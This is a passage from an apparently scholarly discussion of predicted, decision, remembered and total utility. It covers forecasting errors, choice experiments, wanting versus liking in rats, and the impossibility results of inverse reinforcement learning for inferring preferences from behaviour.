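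The tenure study compares one group's forecasts with another group's experience, and the groups may differ in other ways. For example, professors refused tenure ten years ago faced a different job market from those awaiting a decision now. Studies that follow the same people avoid this problem. Loewenstein and colleagues describe one in which Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year, with and without a transplant, and asked them a year later what it was. Patients who received a transplant had predicted a higher quality of life than they later reported, and those who did not had predicted a lower one. A study of people taking HIV tests found similar results.

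Predictions about illness can also help separate neglected adaptation from misplaced attention, because different prompts should correct each error. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people without kidney disease guess that quality of life on dialysis is 0.39, while dialysis patients report 0.56. If healthy people are thinking too much about the dialysis machine, reminding them of the rest of a patient's life should raise their guesses. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried a range of such reminders, and the guesses went down. Getting people to think carefully about adaptation sometimes brought their guesses closer to the patients' reports. This suggests that attention is not the main reason for this error, though we can learn little from it about the California case, which involved a pleasant climate rather than a serious disease.

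Another possibility is that neither group is wrong and patients use the scale differently, giving a score of 0.56 to a life that a healthy person would score 0.39. Kahneman had the same worry about satisfaction scores. Researchers tested this explanation for dialysis by making the scale more precise, and the difference between patients and non-patients increased.

Another reason, according to Kahneman and colleagues, is that people judge a lasting state by imagining the change into it. When asked what it is like to be paraplegic, they imagine becoming paraplegic, but the first weeks after an accident are a bad guide to the next thirty years.

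People don't adapt to everything. Noise seems to irritate people more over time, yet they expect to get used to it. Someone who buys a cheap flat beside a motorway may therefore overestimate how well he will adapt, and the general rule that people get used to things would be bad advice for him.

### A week of repeated tasting

The studies of tenure and dialysis concern rare events, but people can also fail to predict how much they will enjoy ordinary things. In two experiments that Kahneman and the psychologist Jackie Snell reported in 1992, people could not predict how their own liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or pieces of music would change over a week in which they had the same thing repeatedly.

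The projection formula does not easily explain this result. It makes the predicted change a fraction of the real one, so people may underestimate how much their taste will change, but they cannot get the direction wrong. If someone expects to tire of the yogurt and instead comes to like it, no value of a between 0 and 1 will produce that forecast. Kahneman and colleagues report that people generally don't know how much mere familiarity increases liking, and describe popular beliefs about changing tastes as fragmentary and sometimes seriously inaccurate. Loewenstein and colleagues, by contrast, know of only one case, noise, that might show people mistaking the direction. Perhaps people understand large, frequent changes, like those in hunger, but have no real theory about small, slow ones.

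### How large the errors are

By 2012 many psychologists accepted that people overestimate the emotional effect of future events, an error called the impact bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of this bias came from how researchers asked their questions. Researchers often mentioned an event and then asked people how they would feel "in general" some time after it. People could easily think they were being asked how they would feel about the event.

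Suppose a student expects that, a week after failing an exam, she will feel 3 out of 10 about the exam and 7 about things in general. When a researcher asks her to predict how she will feel, she takes the question to be about the exam and answers 3. A week after she fails, the researcher asks how she feels in general, and she answers 7. The researcher records a four-point error, although both of her expectations were correct.

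Levine and colleagues found that 75 to 81 per cent of people asked the general question misread it, and that forecasts improved when the researchers made the question clear. In their meta-analysis of earlier studies, people predicted how intensely they would feel about an event more accurately than how they would feel in general.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, argued that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted the claim, classified studies by a faulty scheme and miscoded some of those it included. They also objected that it averaged conditions the original researchers had designed to increase the error with conditions designed to reduce it. Such an average tells us little about how large the error normally is. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern of results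 stayed the same after they made the exclusions and recoding their critics wanted.

The two sides disagree less than their titles imply. According to Wilson and Gilbert, their opponents accept that people may overestimate how long a feeling will last, and deny only that people overestimate its initial intensity as much as researchers had thought. Duration matters more for a decision with consequences over many years. Someone deciding whether to accept a job in another city needs to know how she will feel in the third year more than how excited she will be in the first week.

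Misreading the question may not be confined to questionnaires. Total utility depends on all the moments of a person's life, and in most of them she isn't thinking about the exam. If she decides how hard to work, or whether to take the course at all, by asking herself how she would feel about failing, she is answering the narrow question when she needs to know how she would feel in general. The misreading would then be a real mistake in her life. The experiments show that people can answer the broad question better when someone points it out, but they don't show which question people ask themselves without that prompt.

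### Where forecasts are good

Doré and colleagues (2016) followed Americans' feelings about the attacks of September 11, 2001, and their predictions of those feelings, over ten years. They note that psychologists have studied what makes forecasts accurate far less than what makes them inaccurate. The literature therefore probably makes people seem worse at predicting their feelings than they are. Nearly everyone can tell whether an event will make them feel good or bad. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches well-being, concluded in *Affective forecasting* (2025) that there were no notable errors in such predictions to discuss. Gilbert and colleagues likewise say that most people know they would prefer a weekend in Paris to gallbladder surgery.

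Forecasts should be best when the outcome is familiar and immediate, because all three sources of error then have little effect. If a hungry man orders a sandwich he has often eaten and will eat it in five minutes, his present and future states are the same, so the two terms in the projection formula are equal and the size of a makes no difference. He will pay attention to the sandwich when he eats it, much as he does now, and he will have no time to get used to it.

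Both conditions matter. Hunger is familiar, but the office workers still misjudged it a week ahead. A first-time parachutist at the open aircraft door is about to jump, but has no earlier jump to compare it with. Choices of careers, cities and spouses usually meet neither condition, since people make them rarely and live with the results for years.

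## Decision utility: the weight an outcome carries in a choice

Someone who could forecast her own enjoyment perfectly might still choose an option she expected to enjoy less. For example, she might take a dull job to support her parents. Observers infer decision utility only from choices, so the job's decision utility includes the weight she gives to her parents' needs.

### Measuring utility from gambles

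A single choice shows only which of two options has more decision utility. Decision theorists measure the difference with gambles, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

Suppose the outcomes are sums of money from 0 to 100. We can pick the numbers for the two ends of the scale freely, so let u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. We then offer a man a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 100 or nothing, and vary the sure amount until he doesn't care which he gets. If this happens at 40, then 40 for sure and the gamble have the same utility. The theory values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. So

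u(40) = 0.5 × u(100) + 0.5 × u(0) = 0.5.

More questions fill in the rest of the scale. If he is indifferent between 15 for sure and an even chance of 40 or nothing, then u(15) = 0.25. If he is indifferent between 65 for sure and an even chance of 40 or 100, then u(65) = 0.75. These utilities predict his answer to a new question. An even chance of 15 or 65 has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as 40 for sure, so he should be indifferent between the two. If he clearly prefers one, his choices do not fit the theory.

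Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a scale of this kind exists for anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms. The person must be able to rank all the gambles, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. In that case, some gamble between A and C must also be exactly as good to her as B. Finally, if she prefers A to B, she must prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

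The scale is unique except for its unit and its zero point. If u represents a person's choices, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, but no other transformation of u represents their choices among all gambles.

| Amount | u | 20u + 30 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 35 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 45 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 1 |

The third column describes the man's choices as well as the second does. On that scale, an even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected value of 40, which is also the value of the sure 40. The last column keeps the amounts in the right order but doesn't fit his choice about the gamble, because the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 and the sure 40 has a value of 0.25.

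The step from 0 to 40 matters as much to the man's choices as the step from 40 to 100, because this is true in both the second and third columns. But we can't say that 100 has twice the utility of 40, because that is true only in the second column. The zero of decision utility is also arbitrary, whereas the zero of instant utility marks a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

The man's choices do not show that 40 would give him half as much pleasure as 100. Two people could make exactly the choices described above for different reasons. Anna would get half as much pleasure from 40 as from 100, and she chooses whatever gives her the most pleasure on average. Ben's pleasure is proportional to the money, so 40 would give him only 0.4 of the pleasure of 100, but he dislikes risk and will accept less pleasure on average to be sure of getting some. If h(x) is the pleasure a sum gives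 and g is a person's attitude to risking pleasure, then u(x) = g(h(x)). Choices between gambles reveal u, but they can't separate g from h.

The number also depends on the assumption that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Many people seem to underweight moderate and high probabilities when the alternative is a sure thing. If the man gave an even chance a weight of only 0.42, the same indifference would imply that u(40) = 0.42.

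### Choosing something other than happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people would choose the option they thought would make them happier. They gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people, drawn from patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep on work nights and a job paying $140,000 that had unusual hours and allowed about six. Respondents said which job they would choose and which they thought would give them more happiness or life satisfaction. Because both answers rest on the same beliefs about the future, forecasting errors cannot explain a difference between them.

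The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements were in the same direction. The table gives some results for the Cornell students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Option A | Option B | Expect A to be happier but would choose B (%) | Expect B to be happier but would choose A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job with more sleep | Job with more pay | 23 | 1 |
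| Following an interest | More practical career | 35 | 3 |
| More sociable college | More selective college | 22 | 3 |
| Visiting family | Saving the airfare | 12 | 5 |
| Apple | Orange | 3 | 2 |

The researchers included the apple and the orange as a check on their method. They could think of no reason to choose a free piece of fruit except to enjoy it, so they expected the answers to agree, and the answers nearly always did.

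Seven of the scenarios set money against something else, such as sleep, free time or being near friends. In all seven, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. This affects one method economists use to price things nobody sells, such as quiet streets. They estimate how much happiness rises with quiet and with income, and divide the first by the second. If income has less influence on happiness than on choice, the resulting price for quiet will be higher than people would be willing to pay.

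Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness was by far the most important single consideration, but not the only one. It alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices, the eleven other aspects without it for 21 per cent, and all twelve together for 41 per cent. On the study's scales, a one-point advantage in predicted happiness went with a rise of 0.46 points in the strength of the choice, compared with 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 for control over one's life, 0.08 for the happiness of one's family and 0.06 for social status.

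Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the difference, since people may think they are supposed to answer them differently. When separate groups answered them, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. The wording also mattered. In the Denver sample, choices conflicted with predicted life satisfaction 11 per cent of the time, but with each of two measures of predicted happiness 17 per cent.

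A more serious weakness is that nobody had to live with these choices. Benjamin and the same three co-authors therefore studied a choice with lasting consequences in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). American medical students finish their training in a hospital residency of three to seven years. They rank the programmes that interviewed them, and a matching system assigns them to one. The system is designed so that students do best by ranking honestly. The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools shortly after the deadline for submitting rankings, before the students knew their results.

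Each student rated their top four programmes from 1 to 100 for expected happiness, life satisfaction and nine features such as prestige and location. The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature carried in the student's ranking of the programmes and in a ranking by expected well-being. The last column of the table uses the students' forecasts of their happiness over the rest of their lives, including retirement.

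| Feature | Weight in choice | Weight in happiness during residency | Weight in life satisfaction during residency | Weight in happiness over the rest of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Location | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Desirability for partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

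The weights in different columns are not on exactly the same scale, so it is safer to compare ratios within a column. A point of prestige counted for about 1.6 times as much as a point of social life in the students' choices, but about a quarter as much in their expected life satisfaction.

Students might sensibly accept a few miserable years of residency for the sake of a better career, so the last column combines their forecasts for four periods of life, using the weights that best predicted their choices. Prestige still counted for far less in this combination than in the choices themselves.

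The results for partners are the easiest to understand. A student may choose a city because her husband can find work there, even if she doesn't expect to be much happier there herself. The results for prestige are harder to interpret, because she may value her colleagues' respect for its own sake or may be giving it too much weight. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers do not say which ranking should guide policy. Only about 18 per cent of the students they contacted completed the survey. Students who had just reported their ranking may also have adjusted their forecasts to match it, which would make the true differences larger than those in the table.

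Despite these differences, the programme chosen from a pair was often the one with the higher expected well-being. This can happen when one programme is better in most respects, because the exact weights then make little difference.

### Wanting and liking

The students in these surveys could presumably have explained why they preferred a prestigious hospital. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studies a more basic kind of motivation, which can attach to an outcome without any such reason. He distinguishes "wanting", the pull that a reward or a signal of it has on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of the reward when it comes. He uses quotation marks because he means brain processes that can operate without conscious desire or feeling.

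Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal could suddenly want something it had only ever disliked. They trained rats with metal levers that came out of the cage wall. One lever, together with a sound, always preceded a squirt of salt solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped, as rats do at disgusting tastes. A second lever on the opposite wall preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared.

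After at least fifty pairings of lever and taste, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of a severe lack of salt, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Several days later, when the rats' salt levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

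A simple theory of learning would not predict this. If a signal's pull depended only on how good its past consequences had been, the lever would not have attracted the rats until they had tasted the salt in their new state and found it pleasant. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates the pull at each encounter by combining what the animal has learned about the signal with its current bodily state. In separate rats, the lever and the lack of salt together produced signs of strong activity in the nucleus accumbens and in a midbrain region containing dopamine neurons, with a greater increase than the lack of salt produced alone.

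The decision utility of the salt rose before the rats had any pleasant memory of it. When the researchers gave them the salt later that day, the rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they enjoy a taste. Over 80 per cent had already done so in response to the lever alone. The rats' wanting therefore differed from remembered utility, but it was still a good guide to the pleasure they were about to get.

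In other experiments, wanting increased without a matching increase in liking. Wyvell and Berridge reported in 2000 that injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens made rats work much harder for sugar when a signal for it appeared, but did not increase their signs of pleasure when they tasted it.

Berridge and Aldridge describe such results using Kahneman's distinction between predicted, decision, experienced and remembered utility. They treat "wanting" as one form of decision utility, which the brain's dopamine system can amplify without changing the other three. Berridge and the neuroscientist John O'Doherty later used the same four concepts. An addict who sees a familiar pipe may feel a sudden craving that leads to a relapse, although he remembers his last relapse as a disaster and expects the next one to be no better. Unlike the choice of a student who sacrifices some happiness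 for her husband's career, the addict's choice need not reflect anything he values.

Calling this pull "decision utility" stretches the term. The method of von Neumann and Morgenstern assumes that a person has a fairly stable ranking of options, from which an observer can calculate a scale. A craving that appears with the pipe and fades a few minutes after the pipe is gone does not give the drug a single position on that scale. The observer could give the drug a different utility in each situation, but would then need to know which situation the addict would be in to predict any choice.

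### Weights that exist only when choosing

In ordinary shopping, too, a feature can matter more when someone chooses a product than when he lives with it. The psychologist Christopher Hsee gives the example of a man in a shop comparing two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price. One pair sounds slightly better and the other looks much nicer. Because he can switch between them, he notices the difference in sound and buys the better-sounding pair. At home he has nothing to compare them with, so he can no longer hear that they are better, but he sees every day that they are ugly.

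This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows a general problem. People usually compare options when they choose, but usually experience only the one they chose. A difference that is obvious when comparing two options may be impossible to notice when using only one of them. The shopper might correct for this by listening to one pair and then, a week later, the other. If he couldn't tell which was which, he would have a good reason to buy the nicer-looking pair.

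Hsee also ran experiments on hypothetical purchases, including sound systems, in which people's choices differed from their own predictions of what they would enjoy. Benjamin and colleagues describe his explanation as being that people who are choosing give too much weight to considerations that seem rational, such as the size of a payoff or a quality expressed as a number, and too little to how they expect to feel. A buyer might choose the stereo with the higher wattage while expecting to enjoy the other one more. The man in the shop made a different mistake, since he probably expected to enjoy the pair he bought.

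Benjamin and colleagues offer a less critical explanation for some of these results, in which the choosers cared about something besides enjoyment. That seems more plausible for careers than for stereos. A student who chooses a practical career over an interesting one may want to support a family, but it is hard to see how family happiness or a sense of purpose could affect a choice between two amplifiers.

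Losses also seem to weigh more in people's choices than in their experience. Most people turn down a coin toss in which they could win slightly more than they could lose, and the same reluctance may explain why mug owners asked such high prices. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky called this loss aversion. It makes the measured utility of an outcome depend on what a person takes as the starting point.

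Suppose a woman counts gains at face value and losses at double. If she starts with nothing, she will prefer an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worth 50 to her, to a sure 40. If we instead give her the 40 first and ask whether she wants to stake it on the same gamble, she sees an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40, worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 80 = −10, so she keeps the money. The final outcomes are the same in both cases, but on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, her first choice implies that u(40) is below 0.5 and her second that it is above 0.5.

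People might be right to avoid losses if losing felt twice as bad as winning the same amount felt good. In 2006, Kermer, Driver-Linn, Wilson and Gilbert tested how losses feel by having people gamble for small amounts of money. Participants expected a loss to affect their feelings more than an equal gain would, but losing hurt less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away and overestimated how much they would dwell on it. The researchers concluded that the greater impact of losses was more a feature of people's forecasts than of their experience.

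On this account, loss aversion in choice comes from a forecasting error, and the woman would gamble more if she knew how she would feel. But people get over small laboratory losses easily, while losing a house or a job may change thousands of later moments. An experiment with a few dollars can't show whether people exaggerate how bad those larger losses would be. The result also doesn't show that fear of regret or disappointment is irrelevant to the person choosing, since worrying about a loss is itself unpleasant.

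### Whether economics needs anything else

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that none of this evidence counts against standard economics. In their view, economic theories are about what people choose, and utility is a way of summarising those choices. Measurements of pleasure or brain activity cannot refute these theories, because the theories are not about whether people enjoy what they choose or what happens in their brains. Psychology may suggest a new theory, but economists should judge it by whether it predicts choices correctly.

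Much of what economists do fits this description. A firm that sells loudspeakers needs to know which pair people will buy at a given price. How much they enjoy the speakers at home matters to its forecast only if it affects what they return, recommend or buy next. Gul and Pesendorfer can also accommodate the other findings in this section by saying that medical students have preferences about prestige and their partners' lives, that a rat's preference for salt depends on its bodily state, and that people who already hold 40 have different preferences from people who don't.

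Gul and Pesendorfer apply the same approach to welfare. In their view, when economists say that a policy makes someone better off, they mean that she would choose it, not that it would make her happier. Gul and Pesendorfer think that advising people on how to be happy is not economists' job.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that it is "not a tautology" to say that people's decisions maximise utility, and that evidence can prove this claim false. That is true only if utility means something other than whatever a person's choices maximise, so they want a separate measure of enjoyment.

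This reply is right about enjoyment, but theories based only on choice can still be false. Someone with circular preferences has no ordinary utility function. The man who was indifferent between 40 for sure and an even chance of 100 or nothing could fail the later test with 15 and 65, and then his choices would not maximise expected utility. So Gul and Pesendorfer make testable claims, but these concern whether choices are consistent with each other.

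Consistency tests can't detect the mistake in the cold-water experiment, where most students chose to repeat the longer immersion, because preferring 90 seconds of pain to 60 doesn't contradict any of their other choices. An economist who saw only their choices could conclude that they preferred the longer trial, or water that warms up at the end, and correctly predict that they would choose it again. The economist would probably be surprised that people almost always prefer the shorter trial when they choose from descriptions of the two. Kahneman and colleagues argue that economists are unlikely to understand some odd preferences, or even notice them, without first studying how people experience and remember what they choose.

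Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this as a reason to read psychology, since they allow that psychology can be a source of hypotheses about choice. They would still deny that the students had made a mistake in any sense that concerns economics. That position is consistent, but an economist who holds it can't also say that people left to choose will suffer less pain, because choices alone don't support a claim about experience.

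## What choices can and cannot reveal

Gul and Pesendorfer make no claims about feelings, so they don't need to infer them from choices. Anyone who does want to learn from choices how much pleasure or pain an outcome brings faces an argument with four premises:

1. Choices express decision utility.
2. Decision utility combines predicted utility with other aims and with impulses.
3. Predictions about familiar things rest on memory.
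4. Memory departs from total utility.

If all four premises are true, a person can consistently choose the outcome with less total utility. How often this happens depends on how far each one holds.

### Testing the premises

Choices reveal decision utility almost by definition, because decision utility is the weight that explains them. They fail to reveal it only when that weight is unstable, as when an addict's craving changes it. An observer who infers decision utility from past choices therefore has to assume that they were made in similar situations.

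Decision utility includes much besides predicted utility when medical students rank hospitals, but almost nothing else when people choose between an apple and an orange. Choices alone don't show how much else it includes. Benjamin and colleagues could tell only because they also asked people for their forecasts.

Kahneman and colleagues support the premise about memory by arguing that pleasure and pain control behaviour directly only while a person is consuming something or escaping from it. At other times, memories of pleasure and pain control it, and people can learn from their own experience to maximise only the utility they remember. This fits the cold-water experiment and the study of vacations, but it is less true of choices in general. The office workers' choice of snack also depended on how hungry they were at the time, and people use descriptions and guesswork to choose holidays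 in countries they have never visited.

The evidence that memory departs from total utility is strong for short, unpleasant episodes. But this misleads a person only if it changes which of two episodes seems better. For example, if two train journeys took equally long and one was more crowded throughout, the one she remembers as worse probably was worse.

The table lists what an observer must assume to get from choices to each concept. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

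| Choices show a person's | if the observer assumes that | Where this is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | her ranking of the options is stable | Weekly shopping |
| Predicted utility | she wants only to enjoy the outcome | An apple or an orange |
| Remembered utility | she expects the next time to be like her memory of the last | Which of two restaurants to go back to |
| Total utility | her memory ranks the episodes as their totals would | Two journeys of the same length |

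Instant utility is missing from the table because an observer can sometimes infer it without relying on the person's memory. Every student in the cold-water experiment pulled his hand out as soon as he was allowed to, which is good evidence that the water hurt at that moment. This inference works only if the person has no reason to put up with the pain, so it would not work for a dental patient.

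### What 22 choices out of 32 imply

Twenty-two of the 32 students chose to repeat the 90-second immersion and ten chose the 60-second one. To turn these counts into values, an observer needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how values, beliefs and errors produce choices. A common one assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value V:

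P(long) = exp(V(long)) / [exp(V(long)) + exp(V(short))].

People who follow this rule usually pick the better option, but they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Dividing P(long) by P(short) gives exp(V(long) − V(short)), so the difference in value is the logarithm of the odds:

V(long) − V(short) = ln(22/10) = ln(2.2) ≈ +0.79.

Suppose also that the value of an immersion is the sum of the values of its moments. The first 60 seconds were the same in both trials, so they cancel, and the extra 30 seconds must be worth +0.79. The observer would conclude that the students liked having a hand in painfully cold water for another half minute.

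The positive sign is probably not due to chance. With 32 choices, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 1.54. Adding the 37 students who did the experiment without the discomfort meter gives 46 choices against 23, which implies a value of 0.69 and an interval from about 0.2 to 1.2. These calculations treat the students as one person choosing many times. Of the original 32 students, the choices of the 21 whose pain clearly fell at the end imply a value of ln(17/4), or +1.45, while those of the other 11 imply ln(5/6), or −0.18.

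These numbers also have no fixed unit. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the scale of the values and the randomness of the choices can't be estimated separately. If the students chose twice as randomly, the same 22 to 10 split would imply a difference in value twice as large. So we can't tell from +0.79 alone whether the students cared a lot or a little. Its sign is meaningful, and so is its ratio to other values estimated from the same people's choices under the same conditions.

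Now suppose that the students followed the same exponential rule but applied it to remembered utility, as given by the peak-end rule. Let each point on the discomfort meter have a value of −w. The worst moments of the two trials were about equally painful, so we can call both P. The average reading was 8.34 after 60 seconds, when the short trial ended, and about 5.69 at the end of the long one. The remembered utilities are

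short: −w(P + 8.34)/2
long: −w(P + 5.69)/2

and the long trial is better by w × 2.65/2, or 1.325w. Setting this equal to 0.79 gives w ≈ 0.59. Pain is therefore bad, as one would hope. If the pain fell steadily, the extra 30 seconds averaged about 7 points. Half a minute at −0.59 × 7 comes to roughly −2.1, counting time in minutes.

| Choice model | What the 22 to 10 split implies | Inferred value of the extra 30 seconds |
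|---|---|---|
| Students compare the sums of all the moments | The added time is good | +0.79 |
| Students compare the peak-end averages | Pain is bad, so the added time is bad | −2.1 |

The same choices produce opposite signs, so the sign comes from the choice model.

In this case, further choices could show which model is better. Suppose students could choose, after 60 seconds, between a dry towel and another 30 seconds in the slowly warming water. If the extra time is worth +0.79 and the towel is worth nothing, 69 per cent of students should choose the water. If students judge the 30 seconds as a separate episode by the peak-end rule, fewer than 2 per cent should. The researchers doubted that anyone would refuse the towel. But an observer with only the original choices would have no reason to prefer one model to the other.

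### Ambiguity when people choose well

The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists estimating preferences and computer scientists training machines independently arrived at closely related models that use the exponential rule. Both groups observe people making a series of decisions and look for a reward function, which assigns numerical values to outcomes, that would explain those decisions. In both fields, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

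Van der Laan and colleagues identify exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour, provided that the exponential rule is correct. Any reward function that fits can be turned into another by adding an arbitrary amount for being in each state and subtracting the expected amount for the next state, discounted for the delay. Over a series of decisions, the amount added on arriving in each state cancels the amount subtracted just before. Only the amount for the starting state remains, and the person can't change where she starts, so every plan gains the same amount and her choices stay the same. Conversely, all reward functions that fit the behaviour differ from one another only in this way.

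Suppose we add 10 to a commuter's reward for being at the office and subtract the discounted 10 from the reward for any action that takes her there. She might dislike her work and not mind the journey under the original rewards, but enjoy her work and hate the journey under the new ones. Both sets of rewards predict the same behaviour. So even if people choose well, their choices may not show when they feel good or bad, and an observer can't recover a utility profile from them.

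One of the reward functions that fits is the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. For the two immersions it gives ln(22/32), or −0.37, and ln(10/32), or −1.16, which again differ by 0.79. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this reward function gives the correct difference in value between any two ways of behaving, even if it isn't the person's real one. To select a single reward function, researchers have to make an assumption, for example that doing nothing is worth zero.

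Choices reveal decision utility, which is enough for many purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated what Danish households want from cars and predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off while increasing revenue. "Better off" here refers to decision utility, so the prediction relies on the assumption that people choose what is good for them.

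The standard model also assumes that people know the true odds. In the version van der Laan and colleagues use, the person's expectations match the probabilities that govern what happens next. Without this assumption, different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choice. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella, and her choice implies an expected loss of 4 from going without it. She might think that rain has a probability of 0.8 and that getting wet would mean a loss of 5, or that rain has a probability of 0.2 and getting wet would mean a loss of 20. The amnesic with two toasters is an extreme case of this problem. Impatience causes a similar difficulty. Choices alone don't identify the discount factor, so van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known.

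### Ambiguity when people make mistakes

If people also make systematic mistakes, the range of possible values becomes much wider. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. He then has to divide her behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a choice model (which they call a "planner"), which turns what she wants into actions. A reward function and choice model are compatible with her behaviour if applying the choice model to the reward function produces it.

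Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some choice model makes the two compatible. The proof uses a choice model that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what she does in all of them.

The table gives five pairs that fit a student's choice of the longer immersion. Armstrong and Mindermann construct the first three for any behaviour. The fifth reverses the signs in the fourth, which can be done with any pair.

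| Choice model | Reward function | What this implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as he does, whatever he wants | Zero for everything | He has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to act exactly as he does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does |
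| Picks the trial he remembers as better | Pain is bad | He dislikes pain and made a mistake |
| Reverses his values, then picks the trial that looks better in memory | Pain is good | He likes pain and tries to avoid it |

Most people would find only the fourth row believable. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

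Running the choice model on the reward function yields the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The first three pairs are close to the simplest possible, because they need only a few more lines than a program for the behaviour. The reversed pair is nearly as simple as the original, because it needs only two extra minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives the observer almost no reason to think that the student dislikes pain rather than likes it.

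If the observer acts for the student on the wrong reward function, the results could be very bad. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the observer follows, there is a reward function he can't rule out under which the policy's shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

They also argue that the believable pair is considerably more complex than the others, because it has to specify how far each decision falls short of the person's real aims. For example, people will pay more for goods after being reminded of a high but irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need such details for every bias. It would also have to specify whose judgement it follows, because people from different cultures judge the same behaviour differently, and the same person can change their mind about what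 is rational after hearing an argument.

### Whether simplicity could still help

The weakest step is the claim that the believable pair is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. If people really do have values and pursue them by a flawed process, the shortest program that produces their behaviour may contain both, however complicated they are. One reply is that the pair also specifies how mistaken each action is, which a record of behaviour doesn't include. The pair must then be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, unless there is a short way to derive those judgements from the behaviour, and nobody has found one.

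The argument may also seem to prove too much, since a similar one works against physics. We could replace any physical theory with an empty universe and a single law that makes every event we have observed happen. This replacement is hardly longer than the simplest real theory, because it can use that theory to generate the list of events. Yet physicists successfully use simplicity to choose between theories.

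The two cases differ in what people want from the theory. Prediction is a large part of what physicists want, and the trick theory makes the same predictions about what will happen as the real one. Similarly, an observer who only wants to predict which immersion a student will choose doesn't need to know which pair is right. But an observer who wants to choose an immersion for the student does, because "pain is bad" and "pain is good" recommend different ones. A defender of the analogy could point out that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, for which the trick theory is useless. This makes the two cases more alike than they first seem, but it doesn't help the observer tell the student's values from their opposite.

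Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains. A strict preference for the shortest program would favour whichever pair has fewer minus signs, but by so little that a different programming language could reverse the result. Counting running time doesn't help either, because the three general-purpose pairs can also run quickly.

In everyday life, people agree fairly well about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and can't have been learned from observation alone. An example might be that someone who gasps and pulls back his hand is in pain and doesn't like it.

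### Assuming what people can be wrong about

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have tried to make such assumptions explicit. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they look for assumptions that are weak enough for almost anyone to accept but still let choices reveal both preferences and mistakes.

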